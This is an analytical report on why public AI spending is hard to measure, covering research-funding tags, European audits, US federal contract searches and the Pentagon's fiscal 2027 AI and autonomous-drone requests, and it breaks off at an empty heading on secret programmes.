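NSF seems to use round numbers for the share of each research area that it counts as AI. For 2025, it counts 40% of cybersecurity research, 30% of research on large-scale data and 20% of research on communication networks. For robotics, the share is 50% in 2024, 40% in 2025 and 50% again in 2026, though robotics research probably didn't become less dependent on AI for a single year. If the true share were five percentage points higher in every area, NSF's 2025 figure for AI inside other areas would rise by about $71 million, or a fifth.

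The Education Department's research institute counts all of its computing research as AI, while DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, counted none of the $948 million of research it reported outside the AI area in 2024. Most of that money was for electronics, and NIH counts about 60% of its own, very small, electronics budget as AI. The two agencies probably apply different rules, or DARPA does not fill in this part of the return, although their projects may differ that much.

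An agency's AI funding can rise in one official table and fall in another over the same years. NSF's budget request shows its AI funding rising from $636 million in 2024 to a requested $655 million in 2026, while NITRD's tables show NSF's AI research funding falling from $825 million to $517 million. NSF's table covers the whole agency, and all the growth comes from outside the computing directorate, whose AI funding falls by $58 million. Biology rises from $20 million to $50 million, and geoscience programmes from $2 million to $24 million. NITRD collects figures on computing research, so it could easily miss a biology grant that relies on AI.

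### Percentage tags

NSF's round numbers work like the tags in the EU's formal system for tracking climate and digital spending. EU officials count an item at 100% if it is mainly about the theme, 40% if it makes a significant but partial contribution, and 0% otherwise. They can tag thousands of items this way without asking anyone for a cost breakdown.

A three-step scale is too coarse for measuring embedded AI. The hypothetical drone programme costs 1,000 million, of which 170 million, or 17%, is identifiable AI. An official who picks the nearest marker would choose 0% and report no AI spending. A colleague who thinks autonomy is a significant part of the drone would choose 40% and report 400 million. With steps of ten percentage points, like NSF's, both would probably choose 20% and report 200 million.

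Errors from coarse tags cancel out if the true shares are spread evenly between 0% and 100%. But embedded AI is usually a small part of a larger programme, so the true share for most items would be below 20%. If officials always chose the nearest tag, they would record most items as 0% and miss nearly all of the embedded AI. If they instead tagged every item containing AI at 40%, they would overstate the total several times over.

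The EU's digital tag can't substitute for an AI tag either. A broadband network and a machine-vision laboratory could both count as fully digital, so the total would not show which one received the money.

### What European auditors found

The European Court of Auditors criticised the European Commission for lacking an "accurate overview" of EU-funded AI projects and for a lack of checks on projects after they had ended, according to Science|Business' *EU missed artificial intelligence targets due to Horizon Europe delay, auditors find* (2024). The auditors also found that the EU had underspent on AI by €600 million because Horizon Europe, its main research programme, started late in 2021. The late start is a convincing explanation for a shortfall, but the exact amount is uncertain because the list of projects is incomplete.

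heise online's *EU Court of Auditors* reports that the auditors also criticised the EU's investment targets as vague and outdated, and its monitoring of investment as inadequate. Vague targets make monitoring harder, because nobody can tell whether Europe has reached €20 billion a year of public and private investment until someone decides what counts towards it. The Council of the EU, which represents national governments, agreed that measurable targets and indicators were necessary but did not want them to create extra burdens for member states or funding recipients. Avoiding those burdens would rule out most of the detailed reporting that could separate AI from the rest of a project.

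France's national audit office, the Cour des comptes, tried to reconstruct spending on the first phase of the national AI strategy, from 2018 to 2022. That phase drew mostly on existing ministry budgets and investment funds so that the government could announce it and start quickly. The officials in charge kept no complete record of what the state had planned, committed and spent, and they had great difficulty giving the auditors consistent figures. The largest differences from the government's published totals arose because officials could not tell how much of the general-purpose funding belonged to the AI strategy.

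The auditors' best reconstruction, which they describe as approximate, is as follows:

| Part of the strategy | Planned (€ millions) | Committed (€ millions) |
|---|---|---|
| AI research | 445 | 588 |
| Defence and security | 410 | 366 |
| Public services and data | 154 | 204 |
| Economy | 390 | 114 |
| Higher education | 128 | 0 |
| Total | 1,527 | 1,272 |

The total is 17% below the plan, but individual budget lines differ from the plan by much more. Part of the increase in research seems to come from joint projects with companies. Public research institutes spent about €160 million on such projects, four times the original forecast, and the auditors say the projects were "almost systematically" about AI. Counting only projects with AI as their main subject might have given a lower figure.

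The line for public services includes about €80 million for the Health Data Hub, a platform meant to bring together the health data of everyone treated in France. Researchers could use the data to train AI systems or for ordinary medical statistics. The platform has operated slowly, partly because of a dispute over storing the data with an American cloud company. The reconstruction nevertheless includes the money as part of the AI strategy. It leaves out several programmes at Inria, the national computer science institute, that are largely about AI but received no money from the strategy. The €1,272 million is therefore a figure for the AI strategy, and the amount France spent on AI could be higher or lower.

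The second phase was easier to follow because most of the money came from a single investment plan, France 2030. The government announced €1.5 billion of state funding in 2021 and eventually programmed €1.055 billion. About €370 million of that, or 35%, had been used by the end of June 2025. In 2023 the auditors asked for one budget document showing all AI funding and its effects, and the government has only partly complied. The auditors found no reliable figure for the private money that was supposed to accompany the first phase.

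### AI inside Singapore's digital programmes

Singapore has had national AI strategies since 2019, but its government was already including AI in wider digital programmes. *Hungary and AI Efforts and Opportunities in Comparison to Singapore* (Ferenczy, 2025) traces this approach to national computerisation plans from the early 1980s and to Smart Nation, a programme begun in 2014 to spread digital technology through the economy and public services. In 2017 the National Research Foundation set up AI Singapore, a research programme that brought together universities, start-ups, the digital government office, the economic development agency and the health service's IT units.

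An analyst can trace the money for AI Singapore because it is a separate programme devoted to AI. In principle, the analyst can also identify the apprenticeships that the government's media and communications authority set up to train AI specialists. The participating agencies' spending on AI in their ordinary work is much harder to trace. If a health IT unit adds a diagnostic model to a patient records system, the cost will probably sit in the budget for the records system. A search of research grants would not find it, and a tag would help only if the unit's officials estimated the model's share of the cost. A total for Singapore that includes only the programmes with AI in their names is therefore a minimum, and actual spending could be much higher in a country that deliberately spreads AI across its public services.

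Ferenczy used public financial records to attempt a full count of AI-related public investment in Hungary and arrived at €4.65 billion. He assessed 22 of the national strategy's goals and found open financial data for only half of them. The goals he assessed include smart electricity meters and roads equipped for self-driving cars, where AI may be a small part of the cost. Three projects account for 98% of the money he could document, and the rest comes to about €93 million.

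## Counting AI through government contracts

Grant databases and agency research returns leave out most of the finished AI systems that governments buy. Companies usually supply these under contract, and many governments publish a record of each contract above a certain value. An analyst can search these records for AI contracts and add up their values. But officials set up the records to track who sold what to which agency, which rarely required knowing what technology a purchase contained.

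### What a contract record holds

Suppose the drone ministry buys its drones under a single contract with an aircraft maker, which pays a software company to write the autonomy software. The record might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Description | Unmanned aircraft, first order with options |
| Supplier | The aircraft maker |
| Industry code | Aircraft manufacturing |
| Product code | Unmanned aircraft |
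| Obligation | 250 million |
| Ceiling | 1,600 million |

A search for "AI" would miss this contract, and the record does not name the company that writes the AI. If the description included "AI", the search would count either 250 or 1,600, while the identifiable AI amounts to 170.

Classification codes do little to identify AI contracts. American agencies use the North American Industry Classification System (NAICS), which sorts businesses by industry. *Understanding artificial intelligence spending by the U.S. federal government*, from the Washington think tank Brookings, found over 95% of the spending labelled as AI under NAICS 54, professional, scientific and technical services, which also covers lawyers, architects and accountants. Product codes, such as the EU's common procurement vocabulary, describe the thing bought, so they can miss AI that is part of a scanner, a vehicle or a payroll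 system. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre that studies security and technology, notes that key technologies often cut across industry codes and that finding the relevant contracts takes expert analysis. Most analysts instead search the contract descriptions, which may be only a few words long.

### The Brookings series

*Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2026), published in May, is the latest article in the series. It counts 1,743 new federal contracts with "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in the description. Agencies had obligated $7.2 billion on these contracts, about 8% of their potential value of $91.8 billion. The Defense Department accounted for $90.7 billion of the potential value.

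Since the previous article, obligations had risen by 966% and potential value by 1,912%. These are not annual growth rates, because they compare batches of contracts from periods of different lengths:

| Contracts taking effect | Months (approx.) | Contracts | Obligated | Potential value | Obligated per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2016 to January 2022 | 64 | 472 | $261 million | $355 million | $49 million |
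| January 2022 to September 2023 | 20 | 489 | $675 million | $4.6 billion | $405 million |
| September 2023 to March 2026 | 30 | 1,743 | $7.2 billion | $91.8 billion | $2.9 billion |

Obligations per year rose about sevenfold between the second and third batches. The midpoints of those two periods are about 25 months apart, so obligations grew by a factor of roughly 2.6 a year. That is still very fast, but reading the 966% as a yearly rate would imply more than tenfold growth in a year.

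The periods these contracts cover are also uncertain. *The evolution of artificial intelligence (AI) spending by the U.S. government* (Larson, Denford and colleagues, 2024) describes the same 472 and 489 contracts as covering the five years to August 2022 and the following year. If the second batch covers 12 months instead of 20, agencies obligated $675 million a year during that period, and later growth was slower, at about 2.2 times a year.

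The contract counts are also inconsistent. The second batch has 489 contracts in all, yet both articles give the Defense Department 657. That figure is probably a running total of 254 contracts from the first batch and 403 from the second. The department's figure for the latest batch, 1,319, seems to cover that batch alone, since NASA's count falls from 115 to 71 between the two articles and a running total should not fall. If so, the department's count roughly tripled from 403 to 1,319, rather than doubling from 657.

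The dollar totals for the second batch may be running totals too. If so, new obligations were about $414 million, not $675 million, and growth afterwards could have been as high as 3.2 times a year.

The first batch has also changed since publication. The original article had 663 contracts and over $1 billion under NAICS 54 alone, while the later articles have 472 contracts with a potential value of $355 million.

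The 2026 article also contains arithmetic errors. Denford and colleagues say the potential value of the Defense Department's contracts grew by 1,605%, but a rise from $4.3 billion to $90.7 billion is about 2,000%. Their breakdown by industry repeats the dollar figures from 2024, so it describes the second batch, not the $7.2 billion.

None of this changes the broad findings that the Defense Department dominates and that agencies now sign many more contracts that mention AI, but the exact growth rates are too unreliable to quote.

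### How a ceiling becomes spending

Larson and colleagues at first distinguished carefully between obligations, which they treated as a sign of current investment, and contract ceilings, or potential value, which they treated as a sign of "future appetite". Obligations rose from $261 million to $675 million, while potential value rose from $355 million to $4.561 billion.

Most of the increase in potential value came from contracts on which agencies had not yet committed any money. Officials had awarded 226 contracts with ceilings of $15 million each and 25 with ceilings of $30 million each, for a combined $4.14 billion, or 91% of the total. Larson and colleagues suggest that officials set each ceiling at the largest amount they had authority to sign for, so that they could place orders later. If so, the ceilings reflect the limits on officials' signing authority more than any plan to buy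 AI.

Without those 251 contracts, only about $421 million of potential value remains, but agencies had obligated $675 million. Obligations shouldn't exceed potential value, so the potential value is probably missing or wrong in some records.

The distinction became less clear as others repeated the figures. Henshall opened a *TIME* article by saying that government spending on AI had "exploded", citing the growth in potential value as evidence. He then reported what the Defense Department had actually committed, which rose from $190 million to $557 million.

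A year later the figure reached an official statistical paper. Fonteneau and colleagues, in their review of earlier studies for the OECD, cite the Brookings article as revealing "a $4.6 billion rise in AI R&D spending" between August 2022 and August 2023. This contains three mistakes:

- The $4.6 billion was potential value. Obligations were $675 million.
- It was a level. The rise in potential value was $4.2 billion, and the rise in obligations was $414 million.
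- It covered contracts of every kind. Nearly half of the potential value, $2.2 billion, was in NAICS 51, the code for the information industry, which includes software publishers and data hosting. Agencies had obligated just $17 million of new money under that code.

Larson and colleagues are partly to blame, because their own analysis links the $4.2 billion increase to "a new imperative in government AI R&D". The mistake did not affect the OECD estimates, which are based on national accounts. But a reader who trusts the paper would think that AI research spending rose in one year by about ten times the actual increase in obligations, only part of which was for research.

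The 2026 article could lead readers to mistake potential contract value for spending again, on a larger scale. Denford and colleagues call the Defense Department's $90.7 billion "98.9% of the federal AI spend" and refer to the contract totals as a "budget". Most of the potential value is in contracts under which the government sets a price for each order when it places the order, so much of the money may never be spent.

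Adding up contract ceilings can also count the same money several times. If the drone ministry signs up three aircraft makers to compete for the same orders, each maker's record may show the full 1,600 million. The records then add up to 4,800 million, although the ministry cannot spend more than 1,600 million.

### Other searches, other totals

Analysts using much the same federal records get very different totals for AI. CSET worked with Govini, which organises procurement data, to compile contracts that explicitly mention AI or machine learning. Deltek, which sells market research to government contractors, published its own count in *Federal Artificial Intelligence Spending Trends, FY 2022-2024* (2025). Stanford HAI counts contracts separately from grants, and its count of grants is much larger.

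| Count | What it includes | Period | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSET | 806 contracts that mention AI or machine learning | 2005 to early 2023 | $0.54 billion |
| Stanford HAI | Obligations after AI first appears in an award | 2022–2024 | $1.9 billion |
| Deltek | Prime contract obligations | Fiscal 2022–2024 | $5.6 billion |
| Denford and colleagues | Obligations on new contracts that mention AI | September 2023 to March 2026 | $7.2 billion |

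Deltek's three-year total is almost three times Stanford HAI's for nearly the same period, partly because Deltek counts more kinds of spending. Deltek's *Small Business AI Spending FY 2022* (2025) describes the portion that went to small firms, which includes $1 billion from two small-business research programmes as well as IT spending with "embedded products and services". A broad count suits Deltek's customers, who want to know about anything they might be able to sell. CSET's count is much stricter, and its researchers warn that it probably understates federal purchases because it leaves out analytic services in which AI is only one component.

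Stanford HAI put more work into checking each match for its *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025*. Analysts started from the core terms in the OECD's Fundstat study and added terms with similar meanings. They searched the full text of the awards, then used language models to score each match's relevance to AI. People reviewed every match that scored below 20%, along with all the high-value contracts.

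The counts also differ on growth. Deltek found that annual obligations grew by only 6% between fiscal 2022 and 2024, peaking in 2023 because of extra orders under a few large defence programmes. Stanford HAI's series rises from about $580 million in 2022 to $690 million in 2024. If these figures are right, either most of the surge in the Brookings data happened after 2024, or officials have become much more likely to write "AI" in a description. Both are plausible, and the records alone don't show how much each contributed.

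### What the searches miss

Low recall is a bigger problem for contracts than for grants because purchasing officers, unlike applicants for research money, have no reason to describe methods. The most obvious gap is AI that comes as a feature of ordinary software. *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, gives an example. The General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing agency, bought software for tracking the maintenance of buildings and equipment, and it came with a chatbot that GSA had not asked for. Whoever wrote the original requirement would have had no reason to mention AI, and the chatbot may not have a separate price.

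Agencies also buy AI through contracts that cover much more than AI. Deltek traced $3.5 billion of its $5.6 billion to Alliant 2, a government-wide contract through which agencies order many kinds of IT services. An analyst who searches only the main contract would miss all of those orders, while searching the orders themselves would find those that mention AI but might count all the ordinary IT work in them as AI.

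Cloud computing contracts are even harder to count. CSET found 827 contracts that mention Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, which offers machine learning tools alongside data storage and many other services. An agency could use the same contract to train a model or to store old emails. The Defense Department's $9 billion cloud contract with Google, Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon has the same problem. Counting these contracts in full would make the rest of the total look tiny, but excluding them would leave out the computers that run much of the government's AI. Only the itemised bills would show how much of the computing went to AI.

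Deltek's count can also miss subcontractors, because it covers prime contracts, which are those between the government and its main supplier. In the drone example, the prime contract goes to the aircraft maker, so a search for companies that specialise in AI would miss the 100 million that the aircraft maker pays the software company. Searching by supplier is also unreliable for large technology firms, because any contractor can use Microsoft's Azure in its work.

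Some contract records are incomplete or missing. CSET found 54 federal contracts with DataRobot, which sells a platform for building AI systems. The Defense Department had twice as many of these contracts as the Department of Homeland Security, but the recorded value of Homeland Security's contracts was seven times as high, partly because the Defense Department more often left out the amount. Stanford HAI notes that 49 federal agencies, with over $5 billion of net outlays in fiscal 2022, did not report to USAspending, the public database of federal awards.

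Even complete contract records can understate AI use when prices are very low. In 2025 GSA launched OneGov to negotiate common terms for the whole government, and by August it had agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. OpenAI and Anthropic offered their products for $1 per agency for the first year, and Google offered its products for 47 cents. If each of the 441 federal agencies in Denford and colleagues' count took all three offers, recorded spending would total about $1,100. Hundreds of thousands of officials could start using advanced AI every day without any visible change in spending. If the companies later charged normal prices, the same use would look like a sudden jump in investment.

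GAO's search shows how much effort a thorough count would need. To choose 13 AI acquisitions for close study, its auditors checked the agencies' public lists of AI uses, read news reports, questioned officials and examined a classified Defense Department list of over 200 AI activities. The 13 acquisitions involved 44 contracts and agreements, an average of more than three each, so an analyst who finds one contract for an AI system may still be missing most of its cost.

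### What the searches wrongly include

"AI" is a risky search term because it is so short. Health officials use "AI/AN" for American Indians and Alaska Natives, and vets use "AI" for avian influenza. The term also appears in company names. In the first Brookings article, the only three suppliers with more than five contracts were AI Solutions, AI Signal Research and AI Biosciences. If the descriptions included suppliers' names, the search would have found these companies' contracts whatever they were selling. AI Solutions had 69 of the 472 contracts in the later version of that batch, while no supplier in the second batch had more than four. Someone may have started removing matches on names, or the companies may have won fewer new contracts.

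Whether other matches count depends on how an analyst defines AI. Deltek's list of top awards to small businesses includes $8 million for robotic process automation, software that automates repetitive office tasks. Many of these programs follow fixed rules and would not meet the OECD's definition of AI, but suppliers often sell them as AI. The same list includes a $4 million contract for "Marketing and Artificial Intelligence Services" for Coast Guard recruitment. Advertising could account for most of that money, but an analyst who counts whole contracts would record all of it as AI spending.

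Contract ceilings vary so much that a single wrong match with a huge ceiling can add more to the total than hundreds of correct ones. Reviewing all the largest contracts by hand, as Stanford HAI does, is probably the most efficient way to improve a count of this kind.

### European contracts

Stanford HAI also counts contracts in Europe. For EU countries it uses Tenders Electronic Daily (TED), the EU's public register of large government contracts, and for the United Kingdom it adds several national registers. TED's records include the buyer, the winning supplier, a description, product codes and the value of each lot (a part of a contract that suppliers can bid for separately). Officials write the descriptions in their own languages, so the analysts translated them with Google's software before searching for AI terms.

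Stanford HAI found about $3.7 billion of European AI contracts between 2013 and 2024, including $1.6 billion in the United Kingdom, $505 million in Germany and $320 million in France. Many of these sums are the maximum that could be spent under a contract, which helps to explain why the British figures vary so much from year to year. They fell from about $600 million in 2021 to about $80 million in 2022, a pattern that one or two very large framework agreements would produce.

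EU law requires governments to publish contracts on TED only if they exceed certain values, but some countries also publish smaller ones, so a country can appear to buy more AI just because it reports more of its purchases. In the 2025 edition, more than a quarter of the matching contracts had no usable dollar value.

The analysts changed their methods between the two editions, and the results for the same years changed dramatically:

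| AI contracts, 2013–2023 | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| United States | $5.2 billion | $3.2 billion |
| United Kingdom | $0.57 billion | $1.14 billion |
| American total as a multiple of the British | 9.2 | 2.8 |

The newer edition's method for American contracts does not count the early years of an old IT contract as AI if a chatbot was only added later. The new American figures are probably better, but Stanford HAI's revisions cut the reported American lead over Britain by more than two thirds in one year, with no change in what either government bought. A revision of that size supports Stanford HAI's warning against direct comparisons between countries.

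### What agencies know about the price of AI

GAO interviewed contracting officials at GSA and the departments of Commerce, Defense, Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs, and officials at all five agencies said AI costs were hard to understand. They were also unsure how suppliers set prices for licences and services.

The Army wanted AI to improve targeting on the XM-30, a new infantry combat vehicle, and suppliers proposed licence fees of around $300,000 per vehicle per year. On top of the price of the vehicles, the fees would have totalled more than $500 million a year, which implies a fleet of roughly 1,700. The Army rejected the proposal and is looking for a cheaper form of licence. If it had accepted, the fees for this one vehicle type would have equalled over 70% of the $690 million that Stanford HAI found in AI contracts across the whole federal government in 2024. A keyword search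 could easily have missed them if the contract described a vehicle licence.

Officials on Project Linchpin, the Army's effort to build shared infrastructure for AI, told GAO that government buyers often underestimate costs because they consider only the training of a model and overlook the cloud services and computing power needed to run it. Those running costs often fall under other contracts and in later years, so an analyst who adds up contracts labelled as AI is likely to miss them too.

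Suppliers' pricing models also affect how closely contract records match the actual cost. For USAi, a platform that gives agencies access to several chatbots, GSA decided to pay for actual use instead of buying a licence for every employee, because it expected most staff to use the service only lightly. The obligation recorded at signing is a fair guide to the cost of a licence, but it may be little more than a guess when payment depends on use.

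Three of the 13 systems in GAO's sample are no longer in use. One of them, which searched veterans' survey responses for signs of suicidal thoughts, never went into full operation because officials decided it did not improve on existing tools enough to justify the extra cost. Spending on these systems still counts as government investment, but a running total of contracts is a poor guide to how much working AI an agency has.

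GAO's sample is small and was chosen for variety, so it does not represent all federal purchases. Still, it suggests that better searches would solve only part of the problem, because agencies often do not know how much of what they buy is AI.

### When the official name changes

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that told federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The law firm Arnold & Porter points out in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026) that the legal definition stays the same. Counts that rely on the definition, such as agencies' lists of their AI systems, should therefore change little, but counts that rely on searches for "artificial intelligence" or "AI" could fall sharply. If half of the descriptions that a search would have matched use only the new term, the total could halve even though purchases stay the same.

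The error is especially easy to overlook because the American fiscal year 2027 began two days after the order. The vocabulary therefore changes almost exactly between two annual totals, and a drop from 2026 to 2027 would look like a budget decision. The latest Brookings data stop in March 2026, so the problem would first appear in the next article in that series.

Analysts can add "super intelligence" and "superintelligence" to their keyword lists, and should search for both the old and new terms in every year. The abbreviation "SI" is harder to handle because it already stands for systems integration, a very common kind of IT contract. Including it would bring in many ordinary IT contracts, but omitting it would miss descriptions that use only the abbreviation.

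The effect will probably be uneven. Suppliers are likely to keep calling their products AI, so descriptions that include product names will still produce matches. Older contracts may also keep their original wording, even when agencies place new orders under them. An agency that follows the order strictly could then seem to be abandoning AI, while one that ignores it seems to be rapidly expanding its use. To separate changes in wording from changes in purchasing, an analyst could sample suppliers that sold AI to the government before the order and compare what agencies bought from them before and after it, whatever the descriptions call it.

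## Military AI inside weapons and command programmes

The US Defense Department accounts for almost all the potential value of the AI contracts in the Brookings count. Analysts can also look for AI in the department's budget, where officials have to describe what they want the money for before anyone signs a contract. But for a single year's budget, analysts can arrive at an AI total of either about $2 billion or over $100 billion.

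### How the Pentagon's budget is built

Congress gives the Pentagon separate appropriations for different kinds of expense. Most of the AI is in three of them:

- Research, development, test and evaluation (RDT&E) pays for research, prototypes and trials.
- Procurement pays for finished equipment, such as aircraft and missiles.
- Operations and maintenance (O&M) pays for running costs, including fuel, repairs, training, and many software licences and cloud services.

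Officials divide RDT&E money into program elements, numbered budget lines that each cover a group of related projects. Procurement has similar lines for equipment. Justification books describe what each line pays for, and an analyst can search them for mentions of AI. A mention does not show how much of the money goes to AI, because one program element may cover both an aircraft's engine and its software.

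O&M budgets are mostly organised by activity, such as flying hours or running bases, so an annual licence for AI software can be hidden in a headquarters' running costs. In the invented drone programme, the ministry would pay for 160 million of the 170 million of identifiable AI from its research budget, and the other 10 million, for computing during live missions, from its O&M budget. If the ministry rented the autonomy software for 100 million in annual fees instead of developing it, the research budget would contain only 60 million of AI. An analyst who searched only that budget would report a fall in AI spending of more than 60%, although the drone would use the same software.

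The Congressional Research Service reports that the Pentagon requested $343.7 billion for research, development, test and evaluation and $413.1 billion for procurement in fiscal 2027, out of a total of $1.45 trillion. Searching only the research lines for AI spending covers 24% of the request, and adding procurement raises this to 52%. The rest includes operation and maintenance, pay and construction.

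### Two totals for fiscal 2025

Deltek counted $20.9 billion of AI funding in the Pentagon's fiscal 2025 budget, while the Pentagon itself reportedly counted about $1.8 billion. Deltek included the full funding of programmes that only partly use AI.

If the two figures covered the same programmes, AI would make up about 9% of their cost. But the Pentagon may have left out some of Deltek's programmes altogether, so it would be a mistake to use 9% as an AI share for other military budgets.

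### AI and joint command in the 2027 request

The Pentagon has used "Department of War" as a second name since September 2025. The Department of War's *Overview* (2026) of its fiscal 2027 request lists $58.5 billion for AI and Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control, an effort to connect sensors, commanders and weapons across the armed services. Most of this money is for computing infrastructure:

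| Item | Request ($ billions) |
|---|---|
| "AI Arsenal" of computing infrastructure | 46.0 |
| Putting AI into platforms, systems and workflows | 6.8 |
| Two command systems, Maven Smart System and Joint Fires Network | 2.3 |
| Research and development on AI techniques | 2.2 |
| Not itemised | 1.2 |
| Total | 58.5 |

The AI Arsenal also appears as "sovereign AI infrastructure" in the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026). It would fund computing centres in the United States and abroad, containerised computers for units in the field, and some facilities that contractors would own and run. The department wants these to replace the scattered clusters of graphics processors its offices have bought as needs arose. It is reasonable to count this computing as AI if the machines mainly train and run AI models, but $46 billion of infrastructure is a poor measure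 of how much AI the military will put into its weapons.

The Pentagon describes the AI Arsenal as a multi-year investment. If the $46 billion were spread over five years, for example, it would come to $9.2 billion a year. The full $58.5 billion is about 32 times the $1.8 billion for fiscal 2025, two years earlier, but it includes several years of infrastructure and the command systems. The two items for AI research and for putting AI into existing systems total $9.0 billion, or five times the 2025 figure. Even that comparison is uncertain, because the Pentagon may have defined AI spending differently in 2025.

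The request also contains $2.4 billion for "AI-enabled deterrence" and $500 million for "pace-setting projects" meant to speed up the military's adoption of AI. The *Overview* itemises all but $1.2 billion of the $58.5 billion, so the $2.4 billion must either overlap with one of the listed items or lie at least partly outside that total.

A search of budget lines would miss a large part of the AI Arsenal. The Congressional Research Service's report on weapons funding, which covers procurement and RDT&E, shows only $29.5 billion for it. The missing $16.5 billion, or 36%, is probably in spending that the report leaves out, such as O&M, construction and classified programmes. O&M probably can't account for all of it, because the O&M account for defence-wide agencies contains just under $16.0 billion of the $350 billion mandatory request, and that money must also fund things other than AI.

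### What the drone money buys

The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG) develops and fields large numbers of uncrewed systems. Senator Joni Ernst, who chaired a hearing on military technology in May 2026, said its budget would rise from $225 million in fiscal 2026 to $55 billion in 2027, according to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War*. The exact request was $54.6 billion, about 240 times the 2026 amount. Of this, $53.6 billion was for a multi-year initiative called Drone Dominance:

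| Purpose | Request ($ billions) | Share of DAWG total |
|---|---|---|
| Buying uncrewed aircraft, boats and vehicles | 16.9 | 31% |
| Defences against enemy drones | 14.4 | 26% |
| Supply network for autonomous operations | 13.5 | 25% |
| Software and controls that let systems work together | 4.5 | 8% |
| Operators, training, exercises and upkeep | 4.3 | 8% |
| Other DAWG money | 1.0 | 2% |

The $4.5 billion for "collaborative autonomy" is the closest thing to an identifiable AI component, but it includes mission control and interfaces, some of which may be ordinary software. The price of each drone also covers any autonomy software already installed on it, and many defences against drones use AI to recognise their targets. The AI share of DAWG's request could therefore be well above or somewhat below 8%. The supply network includes leased sites and thousands of containers, which would count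 as AI only under the whole-programme rule.

The account that funds an item does not always indicate its purpose. The Congressional Research Service lists the full $53.6 billion in a table based on procurement and RDT&E documents, although $4.3 billion of it is for training, exercises and other work that the Pentagon would often pay for from O&M. An analyst who counted everything in those accounts as research or equipment would misclassify the $4.3 billion.

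### How far the totals overlap

The Department of War also gives a total of $54.0 billion for "autonomous and remotely operated systems". Only $39.2 billion of this is certain to overlap with DAWG's $54.6 billion, although the two totals are almost equal. DAWG's total also includes the $14.4 billion for defences against drones, while the $54.0 billion includes about $14.8 billion for other uncrewed systems, some of which are remotely operated and may contain no AI.

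The three headline figures add up to $167.1 billion, but that counts the shared $39.2 billion twice, so the total without the duplicate is $127.9 billion. Smaller overlaps may remain, since some of the $6.8 billion for putting AI into platforms could be for drones. But the two largest items, the AI Arsenal and Drone Dominance, are separate lines in the same request.

An analyst could defend any of these totals for the Pentagon's 2027 request:

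| What the analyst counts | Total ($ billions) |
|---|---|
| Research and development on AI techniques | 2.2 |
| The same, plus putting AI into existing systems | 9.0 |
| AI and joint command and control | 58.5 |
| The same, plus DAWG | 113.1 |
| The same, plus other autonomous and remotely operated systems | up to 127.9 |

Even the largest total can miss AI inside ordinary weapons. The Army requested $0.84 billion for its XM-30 combat vehicle, and suppliers had proposed the costly AI targeting licences described earlier for it. According to the Congressional Research Service's comparison, the House Appropriations Committee cut the vehicle's funding to $0.32 billion because the Army had asked for the money too early. If an analyst counted the whole programme as AI, the cut would look like a $0.52 billion loss of AI investment, although the committee objected to the timing.

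### Money that depended on a reconciliation bill

The Pentagon requested $1.1 trillion of discretionary money, which Congress provides through its regular appropriations bills. It also requested $350 billion of mandatory money, which it assumed Congress would provide in a separate reconciliation bill. Reconciliation lets the Senate pass some budget measures by a simple majority instead of the 60 votes it usually needs to end debate.

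Almost all the new money for AI and autonomy was in the mandatory part of the request. That part included all the funding for the AI Arsenal and Drone Dominance, a combined $99.6 billion, or 88% of the $113.1 billion requested for AI, joint command and DAWG. The Pentagon's comptroller said the department used mandatory money for one-time increases and for more flexibility over when to commit the funds. That flexibility makes annual totals less meaningful, because the Pentagon could receive a large sum in 2027 and sign most of the contracts later.

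Reconciliation money is also harder to trace. According to the Congressional Research Service, the 2025 reconciliation law funded broad purposes and particular weapons instead of the usual accounts. It lacked the customary explanatory statement linking each provision to a budget line. An analyst looking for AI spending in the law's roughly $150 billion for defence would have to wait for the Pentagon to report how it divided the money.

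The war with Iran created another risk of double counting. Pentagon officials said that a supplementary request to pay for operations could include weapons already in the 2027 budget request. The White House sent Congress such a supplementary request in June 2026, and adding the two together could count those weapons twice.

### What Congress had done by December 2026

By 8 December 2026, Congress had not passed a full-year defence appropriations bill for 2027 or the reconciliation bill. It had passed only a stopgap on 1 September, which funded the government until 11 December (Smith, 2026, *House Clears FY2027 CR, Now to the President*). A stopgap usually keeps programmes close to the previous year's funding. If that applied to DAWG, it would have been running on about $225 million a year, less than half a percent of what the Pentagon had requested.

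The committees that write the regular defence bills had proposed much smaller sums for DAWG. The House Appropriations Committee offered the $1 billion in discretionary money that the Pentagon had requested. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* summary adds $3 billion. If this is on top of the requested $1 billion, DAWG would get about $4 billion, or 7% of the $54.6 billion. The Pentagon had requested no discretionary money for the AI Arsenal, and the Congressional Research Service's table shows none for it in the House committee's bill.

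The Senate Appropriations Committee moved nearly $69 billion of the requested mandatory money into its regular bill, much of it for munitions, missile defence and fighter aircraft. It objected to paying for defence priorities with temporary money. In its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, it wrote of its main priorities, which include drones, "None will be achieved by one-time infusions of cash alone."

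The committee also spread its drone money across the armed services. If the final law does the same, a search for DAWG alone will find only part of the spending. In its summary, the committee calls the group the "Defense Autonomous Working Group", so a search for its official name would miss that passage.

By late November, a reconciliation bill was unlikely to pass. Beinart (2026), in *Coons*, reported that Senator Chris Coons, the senior Democrat on the Senate's defence appropriations subcommittee, said Congress was "out of time" to pass one and expected a final defence budget closer to $1 trillion. On 3 December, Rosenberg and Rainey (2026), in *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military*, described negotiations over another stopgap and a still-unsettled full-year defence budget. Democrats were due to take control of the House on 3 January, after which any reconciliation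 bill would need their support.

*Amendment to the Senate Amendment to H.R. 1520* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which House Republicans proposed on 8 December, would extend the stopgap until 19 March 2027. *Committee Releases Bipartisan Measure to Keep Government Open* (House Appropriations Committee, 2026) announced full-year funding for the legislative branch, military construction and veterans, but the proposal does not include the main defence bill. The $113.1 billion for American military AI in 2027 is therefore a request, not actual spending, and Congress had not funded most of it more than two months into the fiscal year.

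### Secret programmes

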